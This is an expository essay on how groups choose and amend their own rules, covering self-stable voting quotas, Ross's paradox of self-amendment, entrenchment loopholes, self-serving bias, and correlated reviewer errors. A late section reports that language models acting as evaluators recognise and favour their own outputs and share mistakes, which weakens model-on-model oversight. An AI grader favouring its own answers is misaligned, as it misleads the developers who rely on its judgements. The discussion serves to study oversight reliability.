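A dictator who ranks voting rules by their outcomes can always choose her own dictatorship, because it produces her first choice and no other rule can do better. Her ranking of the outcomes also determines her ranking of the rules, so the two choices can't conflict.

This is not evidence that dictatorship is a good way to make decisions. Koray and Slinko point out that an anti-dictatorship, which always picks a particular member's last choice, is also self-selective. It gives that member the worst outcome, so she dislikes it as much as any rule on the list, and it therefore picks itself. Koray's theorem excludes it only because it isn't unanimous, since it picks something else even when everybody wants x.

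Failing the test isn't much of a criticism either. In another of Koray and Slinko's examples, two voters rank five options a, b, c, d, e and a third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. The Borda rule picks b, which everyone ranks second. A dictatorship of the first voter picks a. Two of the three voters prefer a to b, so when the Borda rule is used to choose between itself and the dictatorship, the dictatorship wins. Few people would want to act on that result, because the two voters like what the dictator would do this time, and the vote doesn't reflect what she might do next time.

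Koray and Slinko think the original test was "too strong to be useful", partly because it tested rules against rivals that no society would consider. They therefore allow only rivals from an approved class. If a society approves only efficient rules, which never pick an option when everybody prefers some other one, one more kind of rule passes the test. This kind picks whichever efficient option a particular member likes least.

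In the committee's first example, everyone prefers y to z and w, so only x and y are efficient. If this rule singles out one of the members who prefer x, it picks y. Koray and Slinko say in its favour that the result depends on everybody's rankings and gives nobody an unfair advantage. But the member it singles out could gain an advantage by lying. If she pretended that x was her last choice, the rule would pick x, which would still be efficient because two of her colleagues rank it first.

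### A quota that nobody can outvote

A committee might be content with a voting rule that survives without having to beat every rival. In *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000; final version 2004), the existing rule stays in place unless enough members vote to replace it.

This analysis covers only one family of rules, in which a group of n members votes on whether to make a change, and the change passes if at least s of them support it. The number s is the quota. With five members, majority rule is a quota of 3, and with ten it is a quota of 6. A quota s is self-stable if, for every other quota, fewer than s members would prefer to switch to it.

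The members vote on the quota before they know what they will think of the change. Member i has a probability pᵢ of supporting it, independently of the others, and counts the result as worth 1 if she gets her way and 0 if she doesn't. Her expected payoff from a quota of s is

Suppose a committee adopts a change only if at least s members support it, and member i supports it with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. The probability that the decision matches member i's preference is then Uᵢ(s) = pᵢ × P(at least s − 1 others support the change) + (1 − pᵢ) × P(at most s − 1 others support it).

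The uncertainty matters because a vote on the quota would achieve nothing if the quota is a majority or higher and each member already knows how she will vote on the change. If there are enough supporters to pass the change, the opponents are too few to raise the quota. If there aren't enough, the supporters are too few to lower it.

When all members are equally likely to support change, majority rule is self-stable, and it is the only self-stable quota if the number of members is odd. This holds even if each member has only a 1% chance of supporting change, which might seem to favor a high quota. If seven members supported a change and three opposed it, any given member would more likely be among the seven. So each member wants the larger group to win, whatever its size.

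### Ten members and two stable quotas

Members who differ in how likely they are to support change may not want majority rule. Barbera and Jackson imagine a society of ten in which four conservatives each have a 0.01 probability of supporting change and six reformers each have a 0.99 probability.

A reformer can work out her ideal quota by considering each possible number of supporters. If there are three, they are almost certainly all reformers, so she has slightly less than a 1/2 chance of being one of them and would rather the change failed. If there are four, her chance is nearly 2/3 and she would rather it passed, so her ideal quota is 4. A conservative starts to prefer that the change pass at eight supporters, who are probably the six reformers and two of the four conservatives, so her ideal quota is 8. Every member's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that she likes a quota less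 the further it is from her ideal in either direction.

We can now check each quota:

- Below 4, all ten members prefer 4.
- At 4, the four conservatives want a higher quota, and four votes are enough to get it.
- At 5 or 6, the six reformers want to lower the quota to 4, and they have the votes.
- At 7 or 8, the six reformers still want a lower quota, but six votes are too few. At 7 the conservatives would like to raise it to 8, and they are too few as well.
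- Above 8, all ten members prefer 8.

The self-stable quotas are 7 and 8, so majority rule is not self-stable. The reformers already win most votes at a quota of 6, but there is about a 6% chance that at least one of them will oppose the change, which would usually defeat it. A lower quota would protect them against this.

Lowering the quota would also make it easier to change. If the reformers lowered it from 6 to 4, the four conservatives could raise it to 8, and the reformers wouldn't have enough votes to lower it again. Reformers who foresaw this would keep majority rule. Barbera and Jackson's definition excludes such foresight, because it assumes members compare quotas as if the new one would last.

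### Five members and no stable quota

Some groups have no self-stable quota at all. In Barbera and Jackson's example, three members of a society of five each have a 1/2 probability of supporting change, the fourth has a probability of 3/8 and the fifth 3/16. The formula above gives these expected payoffs:

| Quota | Members 1, 2 and 3 (each) | Member 4 | Member 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.563 | 0.438 | 0.251 |
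| 2 | 0.680 | 0.605 | 0.465 |
| 3 | 0.678 | 0.717 | 0.717 |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.684 | 0.824 |
| 5 | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.821 |

The ideal quotas are 2 for the first three members, 3 for the fourth and 4 for the fifth. Everyone wants to raise a quota of 1 and lower a quota of 5. At 4, the first four members have enough votes to lower it to 3. At 3, the first three have enough to lower it to 2. At 2, members 4 and 5 have enough to raise it back to 3, so the committee could go back and forth between 2 and 3 forever. (Barbera and Jackson name members 3 and 4 as the two who raise it, but member 3's ideal quota is 2, so they must mean 4 and 5.)

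Very small gains can make a rule unstable. When the quota falls from 3 to 2, members 1, 2 and 3 each gain only 0.002 in payoff, while member 4 loses 0.11 and member 5 loses 0.25. Self-stability depends on how many members want a change, not on how much they want it. If calling a vote on the quota reduced each member's payoff by even slightly more than 0.002, majority rule would survive.

Barbera and Jackson show that a group with only two kinds of member always has at least one self-stable quota. They also show that if a group has none, the mirror-image group, in which each member's probability of supporting change is 1 − pᵢ, has one. They conclude that fewer than "half" of all possible groups lack a self-stable quota. The groups that lack one are those whose typical member wants a low quota, because a low quota is also easy to overturn.

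### A stricter rule for changing the rule

The remedy is to use two separate quotas. Barbera and Jackson define a constitution as a pair (s, S), where s is the quota for ordinary decisions and S is the quota for changing s. The pair is self-stable if, for every alternative to s, fewer than S members prefer it.

A pair of voting rules, one for ordinary decisions and one for changing that rule, is self-stable if the group would never use the second to replace the first. Every group has at least one self-stable pair, because majority rule for ordinary decisions, with unanimity required to change it, is always self-stable. Majority rule gives members the highest total payoff because it always sides with the larger group, so no other quota can be better for every member. At least one member will therefore oppose any change to the quota, which is enough to block it.

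A group can also use the median of its members' ideal quotas for ordinary decisions and require at least a majority to change it. Neither the members who want a higher quota nor those who want a lower one can then form a majority. For the five members above, the median is 2. If changing it takes three votes, members 4 and 5 can no longer raise it. The group might prefer to keep majority rule for ordinary decisions and require four votes to change it. This also works, because only three members want a lower quota.

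Requiring unanimity to change a voting rule keeps the rule stable, but unanimity is hard to reach, and many constitutions require only two-thirds. Barbera and Jackson show that two-thirds isn't always enough to keep the rule stable. In a society of sixteen with five conservatives and eleven reformers, whose probabilities are again 0.01 and 0.99, majority rule is a quota of 9. All eleven reformers prefer a lower quota, and they make up just over two-thirds of the society, so they can change the rule. A two-thirds requirement does protect majority rule if at least a third of the members don't want to raise the quota and at least a third don't want to lower it.

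California did the reverse and made a strict rule easy to change. Until 2000, school bonds and taxes needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could pass a ballot proposition, including one that changed this threshold. In 2000, Proposition 39 lowered the threshold to 55% and passed with 53.4% of the vote, which would not have been enough to approve a school bond even under the new rule. Barbera and Jackson call a two-thirds rule that a simple majority can amend "inherently unstable".

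A separate amendment rule raises the question of how the group may change S. Barbera and Jackson acknowledge that one could add a third quota for amending the pair, then a fourth, and so on. They stop at two, which amounts to using S for every higher level. They also leave aside whether a rule can lawfully authorise its own amendment.

### Lasting without being good

Barbera and Jackson argue that only self-stable constitutions will endure. They also write that "our goal is not to say which constitutions are better", and their examples show why that question needs a separate answer.

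In the society of ten, six members usually support change and four usually oppose it. Under majority rule, about six people get their way on average. Under a quota of 7 or 8, the change usually fails, so only about four get their way. Unlike majority rule, these higher quotas are stable, because the six members who would like to lower them don't have enough votes.

A group can also have self-stable quotas that favour opposite sides. In the society of sixteen, 6, 12, 13 and 14 are all self-stable. At 6 the reformers nearly always win, while at 12 or more the conservatives do. If this society were using a quota of 13, it would probably keep it, even though eleven of the sixteen members would rather have 6. We therefore couldn't conclude from its use of 13 that the members had compared the two quotas and found 13 better. As with the committees whose weights for originality ended up at 0 or 1,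 the quota a group ends up with may depend on the one it started with.

Even the claim about endurance depends on the model's assumptions that membership is fixed, that there is a single type of issue, that opinions are independent, and that getting a change you want is worth exactly as much as blocking one you don't. Without that last assumption, a group with two kinds of member may have no self-stable quota. Barbera and Jackson suggest testing the theory on the US Senate, using past votes to estimate how often each senator supports change. Under the theory, the senators who support change most often should oppose making it harder to end a debate.

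A rule can be made more durable without being made better. If changing the quota requires unanimity, any member who doesn't prefer a proposed replacement can block it. The society of ten could then keep a quota of 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 indefinitely, whichever it started with.

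## Rules that permit their own amendment

Barbera and Jackson worked out when a group would want to change its voting rule, but they did not address whether a rule can lawfully authorise its own amendment. Groups often act as if it can. Most written constitutions contain a clause that sets out how to amend them, and legislatures and voters have used such clauses to change the clauses themselves. The Danish jurist Alf Ross argued, most fully in a 1969 article, that a rule authorising its own amendment involves a contradiction.

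### Ross's puzzle

Suppose that under the foundation's bylaws, a change to the bylaws is valid if at least four of the five committee members vote for it, and not otherwise. Four members now vote to replace "four" with "three". Suber, in *Self-Application*, a chapter of his 1990 book on the puzzle, sets out Ross's reasoning as a deductive inference. For the committee, it goes like this:

1. A change to the bylaws is valid if and only if at least four members vote for it.
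2. Four members have voted for a new clause, under which a change is valid if and only if at least three members vote for it.
3. Therefore the new clause is valid, which means that a change to the bylaws is valid if and only if at least three members vote for it.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise. A later change supported by exactly three members would be invalid under line 1 and valid under line 3. Ratti (2019) notes in *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law* that if the contradiction is real, at least one premise must be false. Yet the bylaws do contain the old clause, and four members did vote. Raising the requirement to five votes would produce the same contradiction, but renumbering the clause would not.

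Ross thought that a new law is valid only if we can derive it from existing law. In *A Fossilised Constitution?*, da Silva (2004) retells Ross's example of a son who must obey his father in everything. One day the father tells him to stop obeying. If the son becomes independent because his father told him to, he is still obeying, and another order could end his independence.

Ross also objected that a clause that applies to itself must refer to itself, and he held that self-referring sentences are meaningless. Few people now accept this. "This sentence is in English" is both meaningful and true. When critics pointed to such examples, Ross narrowed his ban to sentences that refer only to themselves. An amendment clause also refers to the rest of the constitution, so the narrower ban doesn't cover it.

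### What could authorise the change

If no other rule ranks above the amendment clause, there seem to be only three possibilities:

- The clause authorises its own amendment, and we face Ross's contradiction.
- A higher rule that we have overlooked authorises the amendment. We then need a still higher rule for changing that one, and so on without end.
- Nothing authorises the amendment, so nobody can lawfully change the clause.

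A rule for amending other rules might authorize its own amendment, depend on an endless series of higher rules, or be unchangeable. These options correspond to the circle, regress and stopping point that we met in trying to justify a standard. Suber notes in *The Dilemma* that revolution can always change the rules, but the puzzle concerns lawful change. He rejects the endless series because no judge or legislator appeals to infinitely many rules. He also rejects the view that amendment clauses are unchangeable, because 47 of the 50 American states have changed theirs. When he wrote, nobody had challenged any of these changes in court as contradictory.

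### Ross's unwritten rule

Ross wanted to allow that Danes could lawfully change Article 88, their constitution's amendment clause, so he concluded that an unwritten rule ranks above it. That rule is to obey the authority that Article 88 sets up until that authority names a successor, then to obey the successor until it names another, and so on indefinitely. Parents might tell their children to obey the babysitter, and then anyone she chooses to take over from her. If she hands over to her brother, the children who obey him are still obeying their parents. On this view, our four committee members have only named a successor to their own authority, and the rule that lets them do so stays the same.

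This removes the contradiction, but Ross gives us little reason to believe in the rule. Da Silva points out that we could as easily imagine an unwritten rule that the richest person in the country must approve each successor. Suber, in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, objects that wanting to avoid a contradiction is not a good reason to think a law already exists, though it may be a good reason to make one.

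Ross could answer that his rule describes what Danes actually do. He observed that the public, leading politicians and the courts would regard any other way of changing Article 88 as illegal. But this doesn't show that the rule behind their behaviour is unchangeable. The philosopher Norbert Hoerster imagined settlers on a desert island who adopt Ross's rule, and whose descendants replace the amendment clause 99 times. By then nobody may know what the settlers agreed, but Hoerster thought this wouldn't matter, because the islanders would only need to know whether their community accepts the present clause.

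### Hart's appeal to time

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that the old and new clauses don't contradict each other because they apply at different times. People use the old procedure until they replace it, and the new one after that. If the committee's change takes effect on 1 May, a proposal with three votes fails in April but passes in June.

In *Attempts to Dissolve the Paradox*, Suber reports two answers from Ross. One is that the clauses contradict each other in content even if they are never in force together. That is true of the clauses as the committee wrote them, but not if each clause states the dates on which it applies. Suber grants that such careful wording would probably work.

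Ross's other, more serious answer is that the new clause gets its authority from the old one, which is no longer in force. In a deduction we can't withdraw a premise and keep the conclusion, and law sometimes works the same way. If a legislature repeals the statute that created a court, the court usually closes. But when our committee replaces its rubric, last year's winners keep their grants. Hart denied that a rule must stay in force to support what people have already done under it. He seems right about the grants, but the court example shows that this isn't always so. We therefore need a further rule or practice to determine which acts remain valid after the rule that authorized them is no longer in force.

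Ratti finds a similar gap in a version of Hart's reply by the Argentine legal theorist Eugenio Bulygin, who treats the constitution before the change and the constitution after it as two different sets of rules. Ratti objects that this assumes the new clause has replaced the old one. Unless the new clause expressly repeals the old, or the legal system has a rule that later laws override earlier ones, both clauses will be in force after the vote. Drafters can easily add a sentence repealing the old clause, but then the repeal, rather than the passage of time, removes the contradiction.

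### Suber's appeal to acceptance

Suber accepts Ross's logic but thinks he was wrong about the law. He rejects the assumption that every legal change must correspond to a valid deduction from earlier law. If it did, every law would need an infinite series of earlier laws behind it, and no legal system could have started. Drawing on Hart's *The Concept of Law*, he argues that law ultimately gets its authority from public acceptance and the practice of officials.

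He compares this to a contract with a clause forbidding the parties to revoke it. They can still revoke it if they both agree, because their agreement gave the contract its force. Similarly, people might accept a new amendment clause directly, whatever the old one required. Suber prefers another explanation, that people might accept that a clause can amend itself despite the contradiction. He gives examples of courts tolerating similar oddities. If a court has jurisdiction only because the defendant supposedly lives in its area, and it then finds that he lives elsewhere, its ruling still stands even though it undermines the basis for the court's jurisdiction.

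This account may count too many changes as valid. If acceptance is enough, the committee didn't need four votes. The chair could have typed in the new clause herself, and it would be valid as long as everybody went along with it. Suber could reply that people usually accept a change because it followed the proper procedure, and would object if the chair skipped it. That is probably true, but a change's validity would still depend partly on how people react to it, so the members might not know on the day of the vote whether they had changed their bylaws.

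Hart's and Suber's accounts are compatible. Putting dates in the clauses removes the contradiction, and people's acceptance can explain why the new clause survives the repeal of the old one. Da Silva argues that nobody can lawfully change an amendment clause, and that people who succeed in doing so have broken the chain of authority and started a new one. On this view, 47 American states have unknowingly done this.

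### Nine states out of thirteen

The United States Constitution came into force in a way that its predecessor, the Articles of Confederation, did not allow. Amending the Articles required the agreement of Congress and all thirteen state legislatures. The Philadelphia convention of 1787 wrote a new constitution that would take effect, among the states that ratified it, once nine had done so. The ninth state ratified in June 1788, and George Washington became president in April 1789. Rhode Island, the last of the thirteen, did not ratify until May 1790.

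This case differs from the committee's vote because the framers didn't follow the old clause. Ross's inference therefore fails at its second premise, before any contradiction arises. Hart's reply doesn't help either, because on his account the old procedure applies until someone uses it to adopt a new one, which the framers didn't do.

According to Suber's *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, the legal scholar Thomas Reed Powell tried in 1939 to reconcile the Constitution with the Articles of Confederation by arguing that the Constitution was not established until all thirteen states had ratified it. But Washington would then have governed for a year under a constitution that was not yet established. The states also ratified it through special conventions rather than through their legislatures, as the Articles required, so even thirteen ratifications did not fully meet the Articles' terms.

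Acceptance better explains how the Constitution became law. Americans elected a Congress under it and obeyed that Congress's laws, and nobody kept the old government running. But acceptance doesn't give an exact date on which the Constitution became law.

### Repealing the protection first

Drafters sometimes try to protect part of a constitution by forbidding people to amend it, or by making it harder to amend than the rest. Lawyers call this entrenchment. It often has a loophole, because the protecting clause may not protect itself. Suppose the foundation's bylaws had these three clauses instead:

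- **Clause 1.** Every grant must go to somebody who lives in the county.
- **Clause 2.** Changing clause 1 takes all five votes.
- **Clause 3.** Changing any clause takes three votes, unless another clause requires more.

Three members want to fund applicants from elsewhere, and their two colleagues refuse. The three can get their way with two amendments:

1. They repeal clause 2. No clause requires more than three votes for this, so clause 3 lets them do it.
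2. They repeal clause 1. With clause 2 gone, this takes only three votes too.

To prevent this, clause 2 would have to cover itself. It should also cover clause 3, or the three members could rewrite clause 3 to override clause 2. A committee that requires extra votes to change its voting rule also needs to require extra votes to change that requirement.

Lawyers disagree about whether it is legitimate to amend away a constitutional protection and then abolish what it protected. The Brazilian constitution forbids amendments aimed at abolishing the federal system, free elections, the separation of powers or individual rights, but the list doesn't include the prohibition itself. The jurist Ferreira Filho argued that Congress could therefore delete federalism from the list and then abolish it with another amendment. He noted that the constitution of the German state of Hesse does protect its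 own amendment rules, which suggests that Brazil's drafters could have done the same and chose not to.

da Silva replies that the drafters had no need to forbid it. Congress gets its power to amend from the people who made the constitution, and nobody can extend a power that a higher authority has granted, just as a president can't add to his own powers. On this argument, a provision like Hesse's is merely redundant. He is right that the manoeuvre defeats the purpose of the prohibition. But his argument rules out every change to an amendment procedure, including one that makes amendments harder, so it also condemns changes that few people find objectionable.

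New Mexico's amendment article had one section stating that only a convention could change another. Suber reports in *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* that the state's Attorney General advised in 1970 that an ordinary amendment could repeal the protecting section. This was an opinion, not a court ruling. Attempts to repeal the protecting section in 1965, 1970 and 1971 all failed.

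Hart distinguished two kinds of unlimited power. People with continuing power can do anything except permanently limit that power, while people with self-embracing power can permanently limit it or give it up. Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, connects this distinction to an old British argument about whether Parliament can irrevocably abolish the House of Lords, one of its own two chambers. We can't tell from these definitions which kind of power Parliament has. Suber thinks that no legal rule is permanent, even a clause that protects itself, because a later generation can always accept its repeal.

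### Valid changes and good changes

Whether a change to a standard is valid is a separate question from whether the new standard is good. Suppose a committee's bylaws can be amended by a vote of four of its five members. If four members voted to let the chair alone change the bylaws, that amendment would be as valid as a sensible one. If a clerk quietly corrected how the committee's rubric treats repeat trials, the rubric would be better, but the committee wouldn't have adopted the change.

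Suber makes a similar distinction when he argues that a law can be immoral or illogical and still be law, although people can still criticise it on either ground. Ross's puzzle therefore doesn't bear on whether a committee should trust its new rubric. The replacement for an amendment clause might be better or worse than the original, whether or not Ross was right that the clause can't authorise it.

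A demanding amendment procedure can provide some evidence that a change is good, since a change that needs four votes must persuade at least four people, though all four may share the same mistake. When an organisation revises its own safety rules, proof that it followed its amendment procedure doesn't establish whether the new rules are safe.

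## What an independent reviewer can detect

The members who vote for a new rubric may all share a mistake, and some may also gain from the rubric. A member whose own work is unusually original has an interest in a rubric that rewards originality, even if she never thinks about her own chances. Economists and psychologists have measured how much such interests change people's judgements and how seldom people notice the change in themselves.

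### Fairness from two sides

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a 1979 experiment by Messick and Sentis about fair pay. Participants imagined that one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten hours. On average, those who imagined being the ten-hour worker thought they should get $35.24, while those who imagined being the seven-hour worker thought the other person should get $30.29. Equal hourly pay would give the ten-hour worker $35.71, and equal total pay would give $25. Both are recognisable standards of fairness, and people seem to have leaned towards the one that suited them.

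In a 1993 experiment on the same bias, Babcock, Loewenstein and several colleagues had 80 undergraduates and 80 law students read an account of a Texas motorcycle accident whose victim was suing a driver for $100,000. They randomly assigned each student to be the plaintiff or the defendant, then asked what a judge had awarded and what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that the plaintiffs' predictions averaged $14,527 more than the defendants', and their fair settlements averaged $17,709 more. These gaps are large, since the judge had awarded only $30,560. Because all the students read the same account and were assigned their roles at random, the roles must have caused the gaps.

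The students then had 30 minutes to settle, and each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a settlement. Pairs whose predictions were further apart took longer and were less likely to agree. This doesn't prove that the bias caused the failures, because stubborn people might both exaggerate their case and refuse to compromise. So in 1995 the researchers varied when students learned their roles. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) explains that some students learned their role before reading the case, and others only after making their predictions. Those who knew their roles from the start were less likely to settle. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found largely similar results.

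The order matters because people who know which side they are on take in information selectively. In the 1993 experiment, each side remembered more of the arguments in its own favour. Someone who knows before reading a draft rubric that her department will apply for grants under it is in the same position as the students who learned their roles first.

The bias can also affect the choice of a standard. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study that also found a self-serving bias in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The researchers asked both sides which other districts were comparable to their own. The answer largely determines what counts as fair pay, since a list of well-paid districts makes almost any salary look low. This evidence is weaker than the experimental evidence because, as Autor points out,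 negotiators may have answered strategically rather than honestly.

### Listing the weaknesses of your own case

In the 1997 experiment, 98 business students negotiated the motorcycle case in 49 pairs. In 23 of these pairs, both students first had to list the weaknesses of their own case. Within these pairs, the two students' predictions of the award differed by $4,676 on average, compared with $21,783 in the other 26 pairs. One of the 23 pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the 26.

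This result is encouraging for anyone who has to review their own work. But the instructions also told these students that plaintiffs' figures usually came out about $20,000 higher than defendants', so some may simply have adjusted for that. On the other hand, Babcock and colleagues had found earlier that telling people about the bias made no difference. People expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

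Stark and Milyavsky had 468 law students act as lawyers in the same case and gave half of them a shortened version of the prompt. The prompt reduced the bias in their predictions of the award, but the bias in their views of a fair settlement persisted. This may be because a prediction is about something outside the student's own opinions. A student who lists his client's weaknesses can see that a judge will notice them too. But nobody rules on what is fair, so he can admit every weakness and still decide that fairness favours his client. If that is right, listing faults will help the grants committee more with predicting which projects will finish on time than with deciding what its rubric should reward.

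Researchers who tried a similar exercise with practising lawyers in real cases found no improvement. In another experiment, offering 100 euros for an accurate prediction didn't reduce the bias either.

### The bias blind spot

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked 24 Stanford students to rate, from 1 to 9, how strongly they and the average American showed each of eight biases. On average, the students rated themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75. The next year's students compared themselves with their classmates, and the gap was smaller (5.05 to 5.85). *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) notes that even children often report being less biased than other people.

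The students didn't claim to be better than their classmates about putting things off, fearing public speaking or underestimating how long a job will take. People notice these failings, at least afterwards, whereas someone who favours his own side thinks that his side is right. In a survey at San Francisco airport, 76 travellers claimed to be less susceptible than other travellers only to biases that are hard to notice, which supported this explanation. But those biases also tend to be more embarrassing, so the survey couldn't fully establish whether the travellers' claims came from ignorance or pride.

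In a second study, 91 students rated themselves against other Stanford students on qualities such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The researchers then told them that 70–80% of people overrate themselves in this way, and asked how an objective measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 said it would rate them lower. Most said their ratings were accurate, and some said they had been too modest. If about half of the 91 really were better than average, more than 30 of the 79 had overrated themselves.

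The third study is closest to the committee's problem, because the students had to judge a test on which they had just been scored. Pairs of students took a supposed test of social intelligence. Regardless of their answers, the researchers told one student in each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the better score thought the test more valid. In these 15 pairs, the students told they had done well rated its validity at an average of 4.53 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the others at 2.13.

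Each student then saw both sets of scores and ratings, and judged how far the scores had influenced the ratings. They saw more influence on their partners (4.30) than on themselves (3.57). Nearly all of this difference came from the successful students, who gave their partners 5.00 and themselves 3.67. The students who had supposedly failed gave their partners 3.60 and themselves 3.40. So people easily spotted bias in someone who rejected a test after failing it, but not in someone who approved of a test after passing it. If a committee of former grant-holders is biased in approving the rubric, its bias is of this less noticeable kind.

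### Language models that grade their own answers

Developers often use language models to grade the output of other models, because human graders are slow and expensive. Sometimes a model grades its own output. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) reported that models used as evaluators can recognise text they produced and tend to favour it.

A model that prefers its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because its answers may be better. Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly and model B answers 60% correctly, with independent mistakes. A alone is right on 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of the questions, and B alone is right on 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. Where exactly one of them is right, a perfect judge would choose A's answer about 73% of the time, since 32/44 ≈ 0.73. If A is the judge and chooses its own answer at that same rate, the rate isn't evidence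 of bias. To detect bias, we would have to check how often A prefers its own answer on the 12% of questions that only B gets right, which requires questions whose answers we know.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) controls for quality by looking only at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong, and measures how often they chose the same wrong answer. Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so counting all agreement would make them look more alike than they are. Models were substantially more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they came from the same developer or had the same base architecture.

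This suggests how a model could favour its own mistakes without anything like vanity. If it chose a wrong answer because it found that answer the most plausible, it will probably still find it plausible when grading it. Another model from the same developer may well find it plausible too.

### What a second reviewer adds

How much a second reviewer helps depends on how often both reviewers miss the same flaws. Suppose each misses 20% of flaws. If their errors are independent, the second will miss 20% of the flaws that got past the first, so only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% will get past both. If they always miss the same flaws, the second reviewer adds nothing, and 20% will still get past both.

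Most pairs of reviewers fall somewhere in between. Error correlation is the degree to which two evaluators make the same mistakes on the same cases. To measure it, we give each reviewer a 1 for every flaw she misses and a 0 for every flaw she catches. If both have a miss rate of m, and P is the probability that both miss a given flaw, the correlation between their scores is

r = (P − m²) / (m(1 − m)).

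Rearranging this gives the probability that a flaw gets past both of them:

P = m² + r·m(1 − m).

With m = 0.2, this is 0.04 + 0.16r. For 1,000 flaws, of which the first reviewer misses 200, the results are:

| Error correlation r | Flaws that get past both | First reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 160 |
| 0.25 | 80 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 80 |
| 1 | 200 | 0 |

When r is 0.5, the second reviewer still catches 80% of all flaws, but only 40% of those that the first reviewer missed. Her overall catch rate therefore overstates how much she adds to the first review.

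A less accurate reviewer can be the better choice if his errors are less correlated with the committee's. If the committee and the reviewer have miss rates m₁ and m₂, and their errors have correlation r, the probability that both miss a flaw is m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)). Suppose the committee misses 20% of flaws and can hire one of two outsiders. The first misses 10%, but her errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the committee's. The second misses 30%, but his errors are independent of the committee's. The committee and the first outsider would both miss 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 8% of flaws, compared with 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% for the committee and the second.

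Anyone using one model to check another may have to choose between an accurate reviewer and an independent one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models were more likely to share their errors, which suggests that models converge on the same mistakes as they improve. Part of this may be due to the questions, because, as the paper acknowledges, some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and accurate models may choose those more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that similarity between models is a problem when they are used to oversee one another.

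A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound decisions, and their errors are independent, at least one will object to 19%. The committee could require both to object before it acts, but it would then lose most of the benefit of having two reviewers.

### Why colleagues miss the same flaws

Reviewers' errors are correlated when something makes certain flaws hard for all of them to see. Imagine 900 flaws in a pile of grant proposals. A hundred of them are invisible to anyone with the committee's training, and each reviewer independently misses 10% of the other 800. Each reviewer then misses 100 + 80 = 180 flaws, or 20%, and two reviewers both miss 100 + 8 = 108, or 12%. This is exactly what the formula gives for an error correlation of 0.5. We can now see what happens when the foundation adds more reviewers of the same kind:

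| Number of reviewers | Missed by all, if errors are independent | Missed by all, with 100 shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 180 |
| 2 | 36 | 108 |
| 3 | 7 | 101 |
| 4 | 1 | 100 |

However many similar reviewers the foundation hires, at least 100 flaws will remain undetected. To find those, it needs someone who can see some of them, even if that person misses many of the others.

Reviewers with the same training share blind spots because they have learned to look for the same things. Two statisticians will both check whether a trial has enough patients, but neither may know that the clinic is two bus rides from where the patients live. People in the same discipline also read the same journals and tend to rely on the same assumptions, including any that are false. A shared rubric has a similar effect even on reviewers with different backgrounds, because they will look for problems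 under its headings and may ignore anything that doesn't fit.

Error correlation is hard to measure in practice, because we need to know which flaws both reviewers missed. The foundation could plant mistakes in some old proposals and see which reviewers find them. But it can plant only the kinds of mistake that somebody there already recognises, so it would probably underestimate how many blind spots its reviewers share.

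### Two committees, the same papers

The machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice tested how far independent reviewers agree. In 2014 its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two separate committees review the same 10% of submissions, and their successors repeated the experiment in 2021. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 25.9% of the papers in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports that, as in 2014, about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had rerun the review process.

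Disagreement about a quarter of the papers can change half of the acceptances because the committees reject most papers. Suppose, in round numbers, that each committee accepts 24 papers out of 100 and that they disagree about 24. Then both accept 12 and both reject 64, and each accepts 12 that the other rejects, so half of each committee's list is missing from the other's. Two committees that each accepted 24 papers at random would disagree about 36 on average, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

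Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, used a simulation to argue that the inconsistency arises because reviewers' assessments are subjective. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in reviews from the records of another conference, ICLR, and uses that estimate to simulate pairs of committees. With three reviewers per paper, the simulated committees disagree about as often as the real ones did in 2021.

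We can infer less from these experiments about how often the committees were wrong. If each paper has a correct decision, then whenever two committees disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. The committees disagreed on 23% of papers, so their average error rate must be at least 11.5%. It could be much higher, because both could be wrong about papers they agreed on. But since they sometimes disagreed, their errors weren't perfectly correlated, and each could have caught some of the other's mistakes.

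High agreement between two committees wouldn't show that their reviewing was good, since they would also agree if both judged papers only by title length.

### Misapplied standards and faulty standards

A reviewer may look for mistakes in how the committee applied its standard or for faults in the standard itself. Suppose the grants committee's rubric bases the score for likely benefit on the number of people the applicant expects to help, with 5 marks for more than 10,000. An applicant expects to help 12,000 people, but one member misreads this as 1,200 and gives the proposal 3 marks instead of 5.

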